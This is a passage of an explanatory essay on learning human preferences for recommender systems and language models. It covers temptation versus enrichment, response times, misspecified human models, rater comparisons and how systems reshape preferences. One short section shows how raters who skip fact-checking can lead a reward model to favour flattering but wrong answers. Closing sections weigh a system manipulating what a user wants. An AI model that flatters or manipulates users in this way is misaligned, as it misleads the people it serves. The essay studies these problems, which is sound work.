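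Some increase in moreishness can be good for the user if more moreish content is also more valuable to system 2. The platform needs to know how moreishness and value change together, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out. The platform could survey users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. It could also check whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit.

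Another test is to interrupt people. Suggesting a break should have little effect on someone who is still interested, but a user kept there only by system 1 may use system 2 to reconsider and leave. Ruth's office could try this by putting a lid on the bowl. If having to lift it stops her eating the sweets, they probably weren't worth much to her.

That conclusion depends on an assumption about what the lid does. Kleinberg and colleagues say that for such tests a designer needs some intuition about how a change affects users, because behavioural data alone can't supply it. They also stipulate that the preferences of system 2, the reflective layer, are the person's actual preferences. Their model shows how to serve those preferences once someone has given them authority, but it doesn't justify giving them that authority.

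### Separating benefit from temptation

Later work tries to estimate the two layers from different kinds of data. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an enrichment u, its inherent value to a user, and a temptation v, its immediate appeal. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from a DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with few other things to do.

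In their model, people choose the item with the highest value of

λ_C · u + (1 − λ_C) · v

and rate what they have consumed according to

λ_F · u + (1 − λ_F) · v

The key assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C, so enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. If λ_C is 0.25 and λ_F is 0.75, a film with a choice score of 4 and a rating score of 8 must have u = 10 and v = 2. Like *Lawrence of Arabia*, it is good for the user but not very tempting.

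Without the key assumption, the estimates of u and v could be reversed. If λ_C were 0.75 and λ_F were 0.25, the same scores would imply that u = 2 and v = 10. The data on this film are identical in both cases, so only the assumption about ratings determines which number counts as the benefit. The assumption seems reasonable, since people usually have more time to think when they rate a film than when they pick one. But some people give high ratings to films they think they ought to like.

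The model also recommends differently from a system that shows the most enriching item. If someone would otherwise gamble online, a lecture on language models won't keep them away, but a popular science programme might. A student who should be revising may be best served by a recommendation dull enough that they go back to work.

This method outperformed four simpler ones in simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items. Anwar and colleagues also tested it with real film ratings, but they had to simulate the choices and assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings. The simulated users behaved as the method assumes, so these results show that it works if real people do too. A study of Twitter users by Smitha Milli and others, which Anwar and colleagues cite, gives better evidence that the layers differ. It found that people were more satisfied with political tweets selected by their stated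 preferences than with those selected for engagement.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) connects this problem to Frankfurt's theory and argues that behavioural signals correlate poorly with users' second-order desires. It cites an experiment in which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. The researchers concluded that people use more digital media than they would have chosen in advance. Setting such a limit, like asking for the bowl to be taken away, is behaviour that a system can observe, but a system that learns only from clicks and viewing time will miss it.

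### What response times add

As the drift-diffusion model implies, response times can help to show how strong a preference is. With the same settings as for Ruth's choice about her messages, the model gives:

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.00 s |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.99 s |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 s |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 s |

In 20 choices, we could hardly distinguish a difference of 3 from one of 6, since the person would make about one mistake in the first case and probably none in the second. But the decision times differ by almost half. For the two small differences, the times are nearly the same and the choices are more informative. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that times add information where preferences are strong. Using times as well could save a lot of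 questions, since *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that learning from choices alone can require many.

Response times are comparable only under similar conditions. Suppose one rater takes 1 second over an easy comparison and 2 over a hard one, while another takes 4 and 6. If we ranked all four by speed, the first rater's hard comparison would seem to show a stronger preference than the second rater's easy one. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by ranking comparisons only within groups, for instance those made by the same rater. It then trains a model so that faster choices correspond to larger differences in utility within each group. The method uses only the order of the times, so one very long pause doesn't distort the result much.

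With simulated choices and response times, this method matched the accuracy of the standard Bradley–Terry model using 61–83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on language models and simulated control tasks, but with other signals of preference strength instead of response times. These results don't show how well it would work with the response times of real raters, who get tired and distracted.

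A more basic problem is that someone like Ruth reaches for her phone quickly out of habit. A method that treats speed as strength would infer that she has a very strong preference for her messages. If she thinks for a while before asking for the bowl to be taken away, it would infer that she hardly minds the sweets. Response times can therefore make the single-chooser error worse unless the system first separates habitual acts from considered ones. It can't do that by speed alone, because people also decide quickly when they are sure.

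### How accurate must the model be?

Any practical model of behaviour will be wrong in some details. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, investigate how much this distorts the inferred reward. They first prove that when actions are continuous, such as choosing how many minutes to read, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

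For example, suppose Ruth reads messages for 12.3 minutes on Monday and 7.8 on Tuesday, and the system infers that she enjoys it. In fact she dislikes it, and she behaves almost exactly as the system's model of such a person predicts, except that she tends to stop at 12.3 and 7.8 minutes. This exception covers so few possible times that it hardly affects the model's overall accuracy, but it accounts for all the data. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the error has to occur at exactly the actions that the system happened to record.

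They also prove a more optimistic result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

D measures how far the model is from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person is in. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. If c is 0.2 and D is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.1, and halving D would halve that limit.

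The result requires behaviour to respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues find that many natural biases meet this condition. In their experiments, some using data from real people, they tested simple grids and a spacecraft-landing game, and found that small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the inferred reward. By contrast, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate conclude from their mathematical work that even mild errors in the assumed behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

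People with internal conflicts may not meet the condition. If Ruth came to like sweets a little more, she might be happier to keep the bowl, but if she came to like them so much that she couldn't stop eating them, she might ask the system to remove it. Her choice would then reverse as the reward increased.

The single-chooser error is not small either. If Ruth's requests reveal her true reward of −2.20, the Boltzmann rule predicts that she will eat on 10% of days, but she eats on 95%. D is then about 2. With two options and β = 1, c can't be more than ¼, so the formula's upper limit on the squared error is at least 16, which corresponds to an error of 4 units of reward. Even if she met the condition, such a loose limit would be almost useless. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique reward, which sets aside the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

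### What raters' comparisons measure

Companies that train language models on human comparisons can make the same error with thousands of people. Suppose raters compare a correct but blunt answer with a flattering one that contains a mistake. When they check the facts, 90% choose the correct answer, and when they don't, 90% choose the flattering one. If they check the facts in 40% of comparisons, the flattering answer wins 58% overall, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward 0.32 higher. If they check in 60%, the correct answer gets a reward 0.32 higher.

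The raters have strong preferences either way, equivalent to a difference of 2.20, but the model learns a weak one whose direction depends on how often they check. The learned preference partly reflects how much time the raters had. Using agreement between raters to estimate the strength of a preference, as Kaufmann and colleagues do for language models, wouldn't help, because it would also indicate that the preference is weak.

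Raters may also be answering different questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that common practice mixes judgements about particular norms with overall preferences. One rater might choose the answer less likely to cause harm, while another chooses the one they enjoyed more. A rater comparing two poems about a goldfish may have had no preference before being asked, and the evidence on constructed preferences suggests that the wording of the question could influence the result.

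Better questions would help, but someone has to choose them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask them to choose between telling the truth and being kind. The researcher needs some idea of what integrity is to know that this question is relevant.

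### Measuring a preference and changing it

A system that acts on what it learns can change what it measures. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on an online platform. In an effort to moderate content, the platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good, which changed what people looked at. Its recommender system learned from this behaviour and adjusted their feeds. The changes in engagement outlasted the campaign, which had unintentionally made the platform more engaging.

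The paper suggests that platforms could use such campaigns deliberately to discover hidden preferences. But the campaign may have either shown people something they would have liked all along or created the liking, and the recommender would have learned the same thing either way. Comparing users who saw the campaign with users who didn't shows that it had an effect, but not which kind. Armstrong limited his method to one-step hypotheticals because of this problem, but a recommender system intervenes every time someone opens the app.

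*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) models how a person's preferences change as they interact with an AI system. Their next preferences depend on their current preferences and beliefs, the state of the world, what the system does, and how it presents information. The paper builds on work by Micah Carroll and others, who noticed that existing methods favour preferences from different times. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people had when they demonstrated a task, learning from human feedback favours their evaluations after the interaction, and engagement-based recommendation favours what they want in the moment.

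Carroll and his co-authors propose a cautious rule: a system should follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might have. The rule would forbid the office system from weaning Ruth off sweets, because the Ruth who wants sweets would object, even though the Ruth who had lost interest in them would be grateful. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend it. But leaving the bowl on the desk every day also influences what Ruth wants, so treating that as neutral favours whatever habits she already has.

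### Changing the target

Some researchers conclude that AI systems shouldn't aim at preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a system should follow the standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a system with a narrower task would follow the norms of that task.

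This would settle many ordinary cases. A good office assistant takes the bowl away when Ruth asks, without calculating how much she enjoys sweets. But which layer an assistant should respond to depends on its role. We expect a waiter to bring dessert to anyone who orders it, and a dietician to ask whether it fits the client's plans. A general-purpose assistant might have to act as both in the same conversation. The people who negotiate the role therefore have to choose between layers. They can at least choose openly and change the choice if it works badly, which is better than leaving it hidden in the weights of a reward model.

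Edelman and colleagues want to represent the reasons behind people's choices. They object that a preference ordering treats values, addictions, fads and social pressure alike. If someone puts a career before relationships, the ordering is the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", a family of structured representations that would distinguish values from other influences and record how those values support one another.

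Such a model could have prevented the mistake with the plate. If it had included Ruth's reason for wanting the bowl gone, which was that she hoped for more energy for her children, the system would have inferred that sweets on a plate were no better. This is an advantage over a list of rankings, and it should matter even more in new situations. But Ruth may also value small pleasures, as Joe does in the cafeteria. A thick model would then contain two genuine values that support different choices. It would also need a rule for what counts as a value, and Edelman and colleagues rely on what most people would recognise as one. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

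Kanwal and Tran keep preferences but aim to regulate how they change. They distinguish four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. An AI system would try to improve a person's well-being within limits they call meta-preferences. These are rules about how the system may influence someone, and the person needn't hold them. One rule limits conflict between the layers. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, still endorse what happened.

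The first of these limits doesn't favour any layer. Suppose Ruth would eat sweets on 95% of days if she followed her short-term wants, and on 10% if she followed her values. A system could reduce this disagreement to zero either by helping her lose interest in sweets or by persuading her not to mind eating them.

Ruth's judgement in hindsight doesn't settle it either, because the system helps to shape the preferences she will judge by. If she stops minding, she will endorse having eaten the sweets, and if she loses interest in them, she will endorse having given them up. Kanwal and Tran know that a system could exploit this, so they also want limits on manipulation. Someone would then have to decide whether the system had helped Ruth to see that a few sweets do no harm, or had put the bowl in front of her every morning until she stopped asking.
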